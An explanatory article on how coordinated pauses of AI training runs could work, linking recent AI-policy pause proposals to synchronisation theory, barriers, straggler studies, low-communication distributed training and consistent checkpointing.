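# Coordinated pauses and staged releases across several AI training runs and deployments

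## What it means to stop several AI processes at the same point

In a coordinated pause, several participants stop under shared conditions for starting and ending the pause. A participant is anything that must stop and wait, which in artificial intelligence may be a processor working on one model, a project inside a company, a whole company or a state. Computer scientists have worked on this problem, which they call synchronisation, since at least the 1970s, because programs that run side by side constantly have to wait for one another. It became a practical question for AI developers more recently. Proposals for a pause circulated from 2023, and in November 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, postponed a training run and asked for laws that would make its competitors wait as well.

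### From training run to release

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights. In a training run, thousands of processors set these weights by working through data, repeatedly measuring how badly the model predicts it and adjusting the weights slightly, often for weeks or months. The first stage, pretraining, uses the most data, and later stages shape how the model behaves. Hardware fails during runs this long, so the system regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of everything required to continue, including the weights, the working quantities of the training procedure and the position in the data. After a failure or a deliberate stop, the run restarts from the latest checkpoint and loses only the work done since.

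In AI policy, the word "checkpoint" has a second meaning. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* uses it for a stage at which a model that has reached a set level of capability needs evidence that it is safe in specified ways before it can advance or reach users. A clearer name is "review point", an agreed stage at which work stops until stated conditions are met. It serves nearly the opposite purpose to a saved checkpoint, which lets work continue. A company that halts a run halfway for a review needs a saved checkpoint as well, or it would lose the computing it had already paid for.

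A company usually puts a finished model to work internally before any customer sees it, and this internal use matters more than it once did. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, much of it because of help from AI. A model that nobody outside the company has used may therefore already be speeding up the development of its successor, and pausing only public release would not stop this. A model reaches its users through a deployment pipeline, which is a series of tests, safeguards and technical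 steps, and often through several channels, such as an app and a programming interface.

An overseer is a person, team, auditor or agency whose approval the work needs before it continues. Large developers are adding several layers of people who check their work. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026 that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators, outsiders with access much like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. The evaluators' job is to verify, report and assess. Someone who can see everything but cannot withhold approval is not an overseer in this sense, and a joint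 stop needs at least one party who can withhold it.

### Why anyone wants a joint stop

A single company can pause whenever it likes, but Anthropic argues that a lone pause "would change who the front-runner is" and accomplish much less than a joint one. The gaps between developers are small. Amodei told readers in November, in remarks quoted by WPXI, that American companies are usually within a few months of one another and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. If the others continue, most of the danger that motivated the pause remains, and the developer most worried about it loses ground. Some proposals therefore call for developers to stop together. *Coordinated Pausing*, an early example, proposes that all frontier developers pause certain research and development if evaluations discover sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Anthropic has said it would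 expect to pause if others at the frontier verifiably did the same, which a commentary from Fudan University described as a "synchronized suspension" across laboratories in several countries.

Some critics reject the aim of a pause. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) cites the group's own research against the claim that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, will end in an autonomous and all-powerful machine. On that view, a pause would guard against a danger that won't arise. Amodei believes in the danger, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance, with or without a full stop. His September essay argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023,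 when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks, but that an extra year or two now could go into alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as intended. The difference between pausing and pacing matters less for the mechanism than it might seem, because under a shared speed limit one developer will still sometimes have to wait, and the others will need to know that it did.

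### Machines, projects, companies

The smallest scale is a single training run. Each processor takes a share of the data, and the processors usually combine their results at every step before any of them starts the next. One owner controls all the processors, and they run the same program. A processor can break down or return wrong numbers, but it has no stake in the outcome.

A company may have to stop several training runs and releases, and they need not stop together. By the end of November 2026, for example, Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January at the earliest, pushed back the full internal deployment of a frontier model and paused the general release of new ones, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. It had also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help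 build its successors. Smaller research projects continued throughout, and staff may use a model during the 14 days for security and safety research once they have judged it safe for internal use, as the Japanese outlet Mynavi News explains in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The holds also end differently, since the 14-day wait has a set length, while pretraining starts only when the company is satisfied with its own progress on safety and security.

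"Anthropic has paused" is therefore too vague to be much use, and an agreement has to name the activity that stops. Amodei's proposals for legislation partly do this by asking for a risk assessment when training of a new frontier model starts, when internal use starts, and at general release. Anthropic was also participant, overseer and coordinator here (the coordinator collects the reports and announces the joint decision), which makes it easy to stop but hard to confirm that the activity has stopped. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter, notes that nobody outside the company had seen the original November date.

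When a pause spans several companies or states, no one owns all the participants. According to Anthropic's essay, a meaningful pause at this scale would require several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with a way for each to verify that the others have stopped. It would also require a trigger, a condition for lifting the pause, and someone to adjudicate. Anthropic adds that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and that whoever continues in secret could inherit the lead. Under Amodei's plan, companies in democratic countries would coordinate first, which may need government help because competition law restricts what rivals can agree on. Governments would then attempt a global arrangement that includes authoritarian states, though he does not insist on that order.

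### Barriers, safety and liveness

The basic device at every scale is the barrier, a rule that no participant passes a point until all have reached it. In a program, a barrier can be as simple as a counter. Each arrival adds one, and when the count reaches the expected number, all the participants continue. If the programmer sets the expected number to three and only two processes are running, those two wait forever. A participant that arrives much later than the rest, called a straggler, delays all of them.

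Anyone who relies on a barrier wants two things from it: nobody starts early, and everybody eventually starts. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, gave names to the two kinds of requirement. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. His first example is a buffer with room for *b* messages, which one process fills and another empties. If *n* is the number of messages in the buffer, the safety property is

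0 ≤ *n* ≤ *b*

at every moment, so that the first process never adds to a full buffer and the second never takes from an empty one. Lamport proves it by showing that the program starts in a permitted state and that no single step by either process can lead out of the permitted states. The order and speed of the steps make no difference. Even an execution in which one process never gets a turn is harmless. To prove liveness, however, Lamport has to exclude such executions, because a process that never gets a turn never finishes anything. In his later and shorter wording, Lamport describes safety as what the program is allowed to do and liveness as what it must eventually do.

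Neither term refers to AI safety. Five companies could fully comply with the rule "nobody starts early" and then all begin training dangerous models at the same time.

Safety and liveness properties also fail in different ways. A safety property is breached at a specific time, such as when developer B began on 3 March before developer E had passed, and nothing that happens later can undo the breach. A liveness property such as "the pause eventually ends" doesn't fail on any particular day, because the pause could still end later. Participants who want grounds to complain about an endless pause therefore have to replace "eventually" with a deadline, which is technically a safety property because it is missed on a specific date.

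### Why waiting and starting conflict

Waiting is harder when participants may not arrive or may report falsely. Theorists sort these failures into two main classes, crash faults and Byzantine faults. After a crash fault, a participant stops and sends nothing more, as when a processor's power supply fails. A participant with a Byzantine fault may behave arbitrarily, which includes sending false reports or telling different participants different things. In a processor, corrupted memory can cause this. The nearest equivalents among companies would be a developer that goes out of business and one that trains in secret.

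A system also needs a default for when it loses contact or information. It can stop (fail closed) or continue (fail open). If an overseer's approval does not arrive, a fail-closed training run stays paused, while a fail-open one resumes once the time for objections has passed.

Suppose two participants, A and B, agree that neither will start until both are ready. A is ready but has heard nothing from B. B may be slow, it may have crashed, or its message may have been lost, and A cannot tell which. If A waits indefinitely, it never starts early, but if B has crashed, it never starts at all. So the two agree that a crashed participant no longer counts, and A decides to treat *T* days of silence as a crash. If B has crashed, A starts after *T* days, as intended. But if B was working normally and needed *T* + 1 days, A has started early. Raising *T* does not solve this if delays have no upper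 bound, because a delay could exceed any limit A chose. In that case, no rule A could follow guarantees both that it never starts early and that it eventually starts if B has crashed.

A can tell a crashed B from a slow one if it can assume a limit on how long a working B takes to report. If a working B always reports within 30 days, silence on day 31 proves that B has crashed, and A can go ahead. Inside a data centre, engineers can often measure such a limit well enough to rely on it. Between two companies, the limit is only a contract term, which a working B could break by reporting on day 35, so silence on day 31 doesn't prove a crash.

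A time limit doesn't help if B is dishonest. If B reports that it is waiting while it trains, A has no silence to measure, and every condition A can see appears to be met. Only evidence from a source other than B's own reports can help.

The argument about A and B is proved theory, as are the results on saving a consistent state and on reaching agreement when some participants are faulty. They hold for any participants that fit their assumptions. Replacing failed machines during training and releasing models in stages are engineering practices, which people trust because they work in use. Applying either the theory or the practices to a pact between companies or states is a comparison that few writers on AI policy make, and it is weakest on motive. Unlike a processor, a company might be late because it benefits from the delay. Companies can also renegotiate a rule halfway through or come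 under pressure from courts and governments, and the proofs cover neither case.

### Five developers and an auditor

Suppose that five developers, A to E, and one auditor agree that no developer will begin its next training run until all five have passed a review. The developers are the participants. The auditor is the overseer, because it must approve each pass, and also the coordinator, because it collects the results and announces when all five developers have passed. The review is a review point, and it is also a barrier because no developer may proceed until all five have passed.

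As worded, the agreement has a safety property, which is that no developer may start a run until all five have passed the audit. It has no liveness property, meaning nothing ensures that the runs ever start, and five developers that wait forever still comply. It also fails closed, so if the auditor shuts down after four developers have passed, no run starts. If A passes in January and E in September, A waits eight months. During that time E can block the other four, and if it was behind to begin with, it may be in no hurry to give up that power.

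The words "next training run" also do not clearly cover further training of an existing model, small experiments, or the internal use of a finished model to write code for the next one. D may also falsely tell the auditor that it has not begun its run. The five could deal with the September problem by adding a date after which the others go on without E. But like A with its limit of *T* days, they would be unable to tell whether E had gone for good or needed one more week.

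## Barriers: how many machines wait for the slowest

A counter barrier needs a release flag as well as a count of arrivals, and both start at 0. Each processor adds one to the count when it arrives, then keeps checking the flag while it waits. The last processor to arrive resets the count to 0 for the next round and sets the flag to 1, which releases the others. Only one processor at a time may change the count, because if two read 3 at the same moment, both would write 4 and one arrival would not be counted.

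A training program passes the same barrier many thousands of times, so something has to return the flag to 0 between rounds. Lecture slides from the University of Illinois explain how the barrier can jam if the first processor to arrive in each round does this. Suppose there are three processors, P, Q and R, and R arrives last and sets the flag to 1. P leaves immediately, finishes its next piece of work, arrives at the barrier again and sets the flag back to 0 before Q has read it. Q then reads 0 and keeps waiting in the first round. P and R wait in the second round for a third arrival, which can't happen while Q is stuck, so all three wait forever even though none has crashed and each has followed its instructions.

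The usual fix is sense reversal. Each processor keeps a private record of the flag value it is waiting for and flips that value every time it arrives, so it waits for 1 in the first round, 0 in the second and 1 again in the third. The last processor to arrive sets the flag to that round's value, and no processor ever has to reset it. If Q is slow to leave the first round, the flag is still 1 when Q checks it, because it cannot change to 0 until all three processors, including Q, have arrived for the second round.

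A pact with a yearly review could have a similar fault. If the "all clear" notice doesn't name the round, a developer might rely on last year's notice and start too soon. Numbering the rounds would prevent this. The analogy is loose, because a company that noticed it was waiting needlessly would ask.

### Trees and dissemination

A single counter becomes a bottleneck as the number of processors grows, because they have to take turns changing it. A tree barrier gives each small group its own counter. The last processor to arrive in each group moves up a level and reports for the whole group, until one processor reaches the top and starts releasing the others back down the tree. With groups of two, each level halves the number of processors still climbing, so 1,024 processors are reduced to one after 10 levels (log₂ 1,024 = 10).

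A dissemination barrier has no root processor and needs no coordinator. The processors are numbered from 0 to *n* − 1. In round *k*, counting from 0, processor *i* signals processor (*i* + 2^*k*) mod *n*, so the signals travel one place, then two, then four, wrapping around from the last processor to the first. Each processor waits for the current round's signal before sending its next one, which then covers all the arrivals it has recorded so far. The number of arrivals recorded at each processor therefore doubles every round until it reaches *n*, after log₂ *n* rounds, rounded up.

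With five processors, processor 0 receives a signal from processor 4 in the first round, from 3 in the second, and from 1 in the third. The signal from 3 also covers 2. Three rounds are enough for all five processors and use 15 signals in total, while a tree could use 8. For 100,000 processors, 17 rounds are enough.

Both designs shorten only the time between the last arrival and the release. Five companies would save almost nothing with either, since their messages take minutes and their reviews take weeks. A dissemination barrier would remove the need for a coordinator, but with five participants, processor 0 never receives a message directly from processor 2. A company in that position would have to rely on one competitor's report about another.

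### What a step costs

Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist at Harvard, developed a standard way of counting these costs in the 1980s and published it in 1990. In his bulk synchronous parallel model, a program is a series of supersteps. In each superstep the processors compute on their own data, exchange messages and wait at a barrier. One superstep costs

*w* + *gh* + *l*

Here *w* is the computing time of the slowest processor, and *h* is the largest number of messages that any one processor sends or receives. A message ten times as long counts as ten messages. The network takes time *g* per message under continuous traffic, so communication takes time *gh*. The barrier itself takes time *l*. Engineers measure *g* and *l* for each machine.

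A better network lowers *g*, and a tree barrier lowers *l*. Neither changes *w*, the longest compute time of any processor in the superstep. If four processors compute for 10, 10, 10 and 14 seconds, *w* is 14, and the first three idle for 4 seconds each. The program's running time is the sum of its supersteps' times, so it includes the slowest processor's compute time in every superstep, even if a different processor is slowest each time.

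Synchronous AI training closely follows this pattern. In data parallelism, each worker holds a full copy of the model and processes a share of the data. It uses that share to calculate a gradient, a list of how strongly and in which direction to change each weight. An operation called all-reduce then adds up the gradients and gives every worker the total. No worker can receive the total until the last one has contributed, so the all-reduce acts as a barrier at every step, even if the programmer never wrote one. All the copies then change identically, which makes the end of a step a convenient time to save a checkpoint.

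*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a normal training step took about 20 seconds in very large runs at Meta. At that rate, with one barrier per step, a month of training contains about 130,000 barriers.

Large runs also split the model itself, for instance by giving consecutive layers to different groups of processors, and each split adds places where processors wait. *ARGUS* (2026) describes a job on about 10,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI training) in which eight slow ones held up the 24 others in their group. That group then entered the all-reduce stage late, and the delay spread to groups that held other layers. The monitoring system had reported a network port as down, so the operators scheduled a network repair. The actual fault was slow computation, and the job recovered its speed as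 soon as they replaced the affected machines.

### The arithmetic of waiting

Suppose each of 100 machines finishes a step on time with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The probability that all finish on time is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so almost two steps in three are late. With 10,000 machines, the probability is practically zero. For it to be 0.37 again, each machine would have to be on time with probability 0.9999.

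How late the last one is depends on how the durations vary. A common textbook assumption is the exponential distribution, in which many durations are short, a few are very long, and the time already spent has no bearing on the time remaining. If *n* independent durations follow it with mean *m*, the expected wait for the last is

*m*(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/*n*)

Each term is the average wait for the next task to finish. With *n* tasks running, the first finishes after *m*/*n* on average. The remaining *n* − 1 tasks are in effect starting afresh, so the next finish takes another *m*/(*n* − 1) on average, and so on until the last task runs alone for an average of *m*.

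For the five developers in the earlier example, with exponentially distributed reviews that average 30 days, this gives 6 + 7.5 + 10 + 15 + 30, or about 68 days. For the last 30 of those days, four developers are waiting for one. Adding members lengthens the wait slowly, and ten developers would need about 88 days. Dropping one of the five would shorten the wait by only 6 days. The spread in durations matters more. If a review were equally likely to take any time from 20 to 40 days, the average would still be 30, but the last of five would finish after about 37 days. Making reviews predictable would therefore help such a pact more than making it smaller. The exponential assumption is probably too pessimistic for an audit, because an audit that has run for two months is usually closer to its end than one that began yesterday. The assumption also leaves out deliberate delay.

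All of this assumes that the delays are independent. If they share a cause, such as a dip in the power supply that slows all 100 machines at once, the machines are late together, and in the extreme case all of them are on time in 99% of steps. Likewise, five reviews that always finished on the same day would take 30 days on average. Shared delays therefore reduce the time participants spend waiting for each other, but they also make spare machines less useful, because the spares are late too. If one auditor has to do the five reviews one after another, their durations add up to an average of 150 days.

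Engineers sometimes synchronize delays on purpose. Python programs pause now and then to clear unused memory. In a large job, these pauses hit different workers at different steps, and each one makes all the other workers wait. Engineers at ByteDance made all the workers pause at the same time, every 500 steps, which improved performance by 12.6% on a job with 128 data-parallel groups.

### Stragglers in real training jobs

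*Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed study of stragglers, examined 3,079 pretraining jobs that ran at ByteDance from January to May 2024, each on at least 128 GPUs. The researchers recorded how long each operation took in a sample of steps, replaced those durations with typical ones for that kind of operation, and simulated how long each job would have taken without stragglers. Stragglers made 42.5% of the jobs at least 10% slower. They wasted 10.4% of all the GPU time, and in about 1% of jobs they wasted 45% or more. The real extent may be greater, because the researchers had to discard many jobs with unusable records.

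Unevenly divided work slowed jobs far more often than broken machines did. In 39.3% of jobs, most of the slowdown came from the group of machines with the model's last layers, which has an extra calculation to do. Another 21.4% showed signs of uneven text lengths. Part of the computation grows with the square of a text's length, so that part can take 32 times as long for one text of 32,000 tokens (word fragments) as for 32 texts of 1,000 tokens. Broken machines accounted for most of the slowdown in only 1.7% of the straggling jobs, although those jobs took about three times as long as they should have.

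Two findings do not fit the simple arithmetic. Bigger jobs were not noticeably slower, and within a straggling job most steps were slow by about the same amount. Independent random delays would have produced neither pattern. Lin and colleagues suggest that bigger jobs were not slower because engineers monitor and tune them more carefully. The steady slowness across steps means that most of the delay came from lasting differences between workers, which someone could find and correct.

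The causes of stragglers differ between clusters. *Straggler Tolerant and Resilient DL Training on Homogeneous GPUs* (2025) reports stragglers in 65% of steps across 350 jobs. They added about 32% to training time and wasted 24% of GPU resources, compared with a case in which every step takes the average worker's time. Communication was the main cause, and GPU computation caused none. At ByteDance the main cause was computation, which the researchers attributed to a dedicated cluster with ample network capacity.

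*From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report on running a 504-GPU cluster, cites an earlier study in which 59% of jobs on 512 to 1,024 GPUs had stragglers and finished 34.59% late on average. Lin and colleagues point out that the study had only 27 jobs of that size, which makes these figures less reliable. The 504-GPU cluster did not record the speed of individual steps, so its operators noticed slow machines only by comparing sessions.

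Amazon has had more trouble with hardware. *Guard* (Liu, Patni and colleagues, 2026) describes "grey nodes", machines that pass the standard health checks but run slowly under real work. Heat is one cause. A GPU at 50°C ran at 1.93 GHz, while one at 77°C slowed to 1.38 GHz to avoid damage. A failed network adapter is harder to notice, because the software sends the traffic through a neighbouring adapter, which adds about 0.3 seconds to every step. The researchers compared machines with their peers during training and tested suspect ones separately. In pretraining on thousands of GPUs, the average step fell from 17 seconds to 10, and the variation between runs fell from 20% to 1%. A better-run cluster would probably gain less, because this one used only 5% of its theoretical computing capacity with standard checks alone and 17% with the complete system. In a test sample, the detector flagged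 12.4% of healthy machines and missed 7.8% of slow ones.

### Ways to wait less

One old remedy is to start more workers than the job needs and ignore the last few. Chen, Pan and colleagues timed 100 workers as they trained an image classifier (*Revisiting Distributed Synchronous SGD*, 2017). In 80% of steps the 98th gradient arrived within 2 seconds, but the 100th did so in only 30%, and the longest wait was 310 seconds. Ignoring more workers shortens each step but bases the gradient on less data, so training needs more steps. They estimated that the best compromise was to wait for 96 of the 100 workers and ignore the other four.

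Developers rarely use spare workers when training large language models. According to Lin and colleagues, spare workers suit jobs that synchronise infrequently, but they would slow large language model training too much and require too much extra hardware.

Another approach lets workers continue with slightly outdated weights. Under bounded staleness, the fastest worker may be at most *s* steps ahead of the slowest. If *s* is 0, this is an ordinary barrier, and if there is no limit, no worker waits. A moderate limit absorbs occasional delays but does little about a worker that is always slow, because the others soon reach the limit and then advance at that worker's speed.

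Outdated weights also harm the model. Chen and colleagues simulated this with a network that recognises handwritten digits. Its error rate rose from 0.36% to 0.47% when gradients averaged 20 steps old, and to 0.79% at 50 steps. Training became much less stable once the average exceeded 15. With 40 real workers and no limit, gradients for the lowest layer of a larger network averaged about 39 steps old. Concern about accuracy has kept language model developers from widely adopting asynchronous methods.

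Researchers at Google DeepMind took a different route in 2023 with DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training. It divides the processors into *M* groups, or learners, each with its own copy of the model. A learner trains alone for *H* steps, perhaps 100, and then reports how far its weights have moved. If θₘ(*t*) stands for the weights of learner *m* at step *t*, the average movement is

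Δ = (1/*M*) Σ [θₘ(*t* − *H*) − θₘ(*t*)]

where the sum runs over all *M* learners. A second training procedure treats Δ as if it were a gradient, applies it to the weights from the previous synchronisation and gives every learner the result. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes the final performance as comparable to that of ordinary data-parallel training, with far less communication.

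With *H* = 100, the learners synchronize every 100 steps, so there are a hundredth as many barriers as when they synchronize at every step. Random delays also partly cancel out between barriers. If the delays in successive steps are independent, the total time for *H* steps grows in proportion to *H* but its spread grows in proportion to √*H*, so the relative spread over 100 steps is a tenth of that for a single step. A learner that is always 18% slower still takes 18% longer to reach each barrier, because lasting differences do not cancel out.

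Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, reduced the waiting further. Their learners exchange one part of the model at a time, continue training while the data travels, and compress each number they send to four bits. This cut the required network capacity by a factor of about a hundred at similar quality. The method needs about 66% more GPU memory if all the extra data stays on the GPU, or about 2% more in their example if most of it moves to ordinary memory. The learners still have to keep pace with one another, so a slow or failed one can delay the rest.

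A team at Google dropped that requirement too in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). A central synchroniser merges the updates as soon as a minimum number of learners, the quorum, have reported. It can also hold the merge open for a short grace window, never longer than the time the learners would spend computing anyway. The team tested this with eight learners on two generations of chips, the slowest of which ran 18% behind the fastest, and added further random variation in speed.

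| Rule for merging updates | Time spent on useful work | Average text score | Average vision score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight learners | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Merge after one has reported | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| Merge after one, with a grace window | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Merging immediately eliminated the idle time but badly damaged the model's performance on images. The grace window recovered nearly all of the loss. The model was small, with 2 billion weights, so the slightly higher text score in the last row should not count for much. The drawback is that the learners no longer hold the same weights at the same time. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) also gives up exact agreement, replacing joint synchronisation with approximate mixing that keeps the differences between learners small. Its results were comparable to DiLoCo's or closely matched them.

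At the largest scale, the worst stragglers are machines that have failed. Salpekar and colleagues found that a run on about 100,000 GPUs has a failure every 18 minutes. If all the machines have to restart together, the run loses up to 10 of those minutes, leaving only 44% of the time for training. When the unaffected copies of the model continued while the failed one recovered, the stall fell to 3 minutes and the useful share of time rose to 80%. The amount of data used then varies from step to step. Tests with 256 GPUs showed no significant harm to the final model, and the conclusion for 100,000 GPUs is extrapolated from those tests.

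These remedies work because workers' contributions to a gradient are much alike, so losing a few reduces quality only slightly. Safety reviews are different because four developers' passing reviews don't show whether a fifth developer's model is safe. Going ahead without the slowest developer also defeats the pact if its purpose is to keep anyone from starting before the others. The grace window may work better for developers, since those with other useful work lose less by waiting.

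### Training spread over several sites

The less often a training run synchronises, the less it needs to be in one place, or in a few places with very fast connections. In *Decoupled DiLoCo*, Douillard (2026) reports that Google trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, a speed that existing connections between data centres can provide. The run was more than 20 times as fast as it would have been with conventional synchronisation. In a simulation with eight data centres, the required capacity fell from 198 gigabits per second to 0.84.

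This complicates stopping a run or confirming that it has stopped. An inspector can no longer assume that a large run means one very large site. The method is also designed to survive the loss of whole learners, so with a quorum of one, closing seven of eight sites would slow the run without ending it, and an order to stop has to reach every site. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* is aimed partly at training by collaborators in separate organisations, in which case the sites may not share an owner.

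The demonstrations are still small. Google's four-region run trained a model with 12 billion active weights, while Salpekar and colleagues were preparing for models with 70 to 900 billion. Distributing training over more buildings also does not reduce the total computing, so it still requires the chips and the electricity to run them.

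## Saving a consistent state across several training runs

Restarting a training run where it stopped requires more than the weights. *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024) lists what ByteDance saves along with them. The largest item is the state of the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into changes to the weights. The usual optimiser, Adam, keeps running averages of each weight's recent gradients and of their squares, and without them the first steps after a restart would be the wrong size. A run also needs its step count, its learning-rate schedule (which sets how far each step moves the weights), the state of its random-number generator and its position in the data. For ByteDance, that position includes a buffer in which its software collects texts of different lengths until they fill a batch. If a checkpoint left out the buffer, the restarted run would skip those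 texts.

Engineers can test whether they saved enough of a run's state by repeating training steps after a restart. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains that after a planned restart, the company's engineers sometimes go back a few steps further than necessary and compare the repeated steps with the originals, which should match to the last bit. An exact match also requires repeatable arithmetic. Some fast GPU routines give slightly different results each time, so Salpekar and colleagues had to turn several of them off before they could compare saved checkpoints from repeated runs.

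### Unfinished attempts in reinforcement learning

Pretraining data sits in files, so saving the position in those files and the contents of the buffer is enough to resume reading it. A reinforcement learning run makes its own data. The model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and a trainer adjusts the weights to favour the attempts that scored well. When the run stops, many attempts may be half finished.

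*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a model by the Chinese company DeepSeek, says that restarting unfinished answers from scratch after an interruption is mathematically incorrect, because short answers are more likely to be complete when the interruption comes. Suppose a model answers a question briefly half the time, taking one minute, and at length the other half, taking ten. If the run stops after five minutes, all the short answers are finished. When the long ones are restarted, half come out short, so 75% of the answers are now short instead of 50%, and training on them makes the model's answers shorter. DeepSeek avoids this by logging each token as the model produces it and continuing from the log.

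Keeping partial answers also saves time. *RLBoost* (2025) describes a test that removed three of six answer-generating instances mid-step. Moving their partial answers to other machines, instead of restarting them, cut the delay by 33% when the interruption came after 100 seconds and by 76% when it came after 200.

An attempt by an agent, a model that runs commands and edits files, has more parts to save. *Belayer* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves the text so far, the files and the running programs, all from the same point between two actions. If the files dated from after the tenth command and the text from after the ninth, the agent would run the tenth command again on files it had already changed. The system freezes the agent's environment while the model composes its next response, when no command is running, and keeps the previous save until the new one is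 complete. Long attempts are fragile without such saves. When the researchers injected faults with a probability of 0.5%, the faults affected about 9% of attempts.

The trainer and the machines that generate attempts also need matching weights. If the trainer fails and restarts with weights from several steps ago, the other machines still hold newer ones, and the run has to go back and redo the attempts too. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) recommends saving at every step, which adds relatively little time because a reinforcement learning step can last minutes or hours, compared with seconds in pretraining.

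### Snapshots that fit together

*A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) gives the standard definition of a consistent set of saved states. If one process's state shows that it received a message, the sender's state must show that it sent the message. A message may be recorded as sent but not yet received. Such a message is in transit, and the snapshot needs to include it only so that it isn't lost.

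Chandy and Lamport, in *Distributed Snapshots* (1985), showed how to take such a snapshot without a shared clock and without stopping anything. After a process records its state, it sends a special message, called a marker, to every process it can send messages to, before sending them anything else. A process that hasn't yet recorded its state does so as soon as it receives a marker.

Suppose processes P and Q share 150 training examples, each of which must be in exactly one place. P holds 100 and Q holds 50.

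1. P records that it holds 100, sends Q a marker and goes on working.
2. Before the marker arrives, Q sends P 20 examples, which leaves Q with 30.
3. The marker reaches Q. Q records that it holds 30 and that nothing was in transit from P, then sends a marker back.
4. The 20 examples reach P. P has already recorded its own state but has not yet received Q's marker, so it records these 20 as in transit.
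5. Q's marker reaches P, and the snapshot is complete.

The snapshot shows 100 examples at P, 30 at Q and 20 in transit, for a total of 150. With careless timing, it could have shown 120 at P, after the delivery, and 50 at Q, before Q sent the 20. That snapshot would total 170 and be inconsistent, because P would have received 20 examples that Q had not sent. Markers prevent this because anything a process sends after recording its state travels behind its marker, so the receiver has always recorded its own state before that data arrives.

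The recorded state may never have existed. If P had sent Q 5 examples right after the marker, and before Q sent its 20, P and Q would never have held 100 and 30 at the same time, yet the snapshot would still show those numbers. Chandy and Lamport prove that this does no harm, because the system could have passed through the recorded state if the same events had happened in a slightly different order, and could have gone on from there to the state it actually reached. The proof assumes that messages arrive reliably and in order. It also assumes that every process eventually records its state, so a crash can leave the snapshot unfinished.

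A simpler method is for a coordinator to tell all the processes to stop. Each one lets the messages already on their way arrive, saves a provisional state and reports back. When all have reported, the coordinator tells them to make the saves permanent and continue. This is easy to get right, but every process has to wait for the slowest save. An ordinary training run is already close to this stopped state at the end of each step, when the copies of the model have just synchronised. Markers would be more useful between separate runs, which have no step in common. A marker only triggers a run to record its state, so for a joint pause each run would also have to stop after recording.

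The worst option is for each process to save on its own schedule. Suppose P and Q both start at 9:00, P saves at 10:00, 12:00 and 14:00, and Q saves at 11:00 and 13:00. They take turns sending each other a message at half past every hour, starting with Q at 9:30, and each message arrives before the receiver's next save. At 14:45 Q crashes and goes back to its 13:00 save. Q has not yet sent its 13:30 message in that state, but P's 14:00 save records it as received, so P has to go back to 12:00. That undoes P's 12:30 message, which Q's 13:00 save records as received, so Q has to go back to 11:00. This continues until both are back at 9:00 and all five saves have been useless. Computer scientists call this the domino effect, and coordinated saving prevents it.

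### How often to save

Saving often takes time, and saving rarely means losing more work in a failure. If each save holds up training for a time *C* and the run saves every *T*, saving uses a fraction *C*/*T* of the time. A failure comes on average halfway between two saves and destroys *T*/2 of work. With a mean time *M* between failures, this costs a further fraction *T*/(2*M*). The total,

*C*/*T* + *T*/(2*M*)

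is smallest when the two parts are equal, which gives

*T* = √(2*CM*)

Young's *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (1974) derives this result at greater length and applies it to an IBM mainframe. The machine took 15 seconds to save and failed every 14.72 hours on average, so the best interval between saves was 21 minutes.

For a large training run with *C* = 2 minutes and *M* = 3 hours, *T* is √(2 × 2 × 180), or about 27 minutes. Saving and lost work each take about 7.5% of the time, for a total of about 15%. Saving every hour would raise the total to 20%, and saving every ten minutes would raise it to 23%.

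Three hours is a realistic value for *M*. *FFTrainer* (2025) estimates that GPU failures alone are likely to bring down a cluster of tens of thousands of GPUs about that often. Two minutes is pessimistic for *C*, which counts only the time that training waits. Most of a save runs in the background, and *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024) reports that training typically waits a few seconds, even though the whole save takes several minutes. With *C* = 2 seconds, the best interval is about 3.5 minutes and the total time lost falls to 2%.

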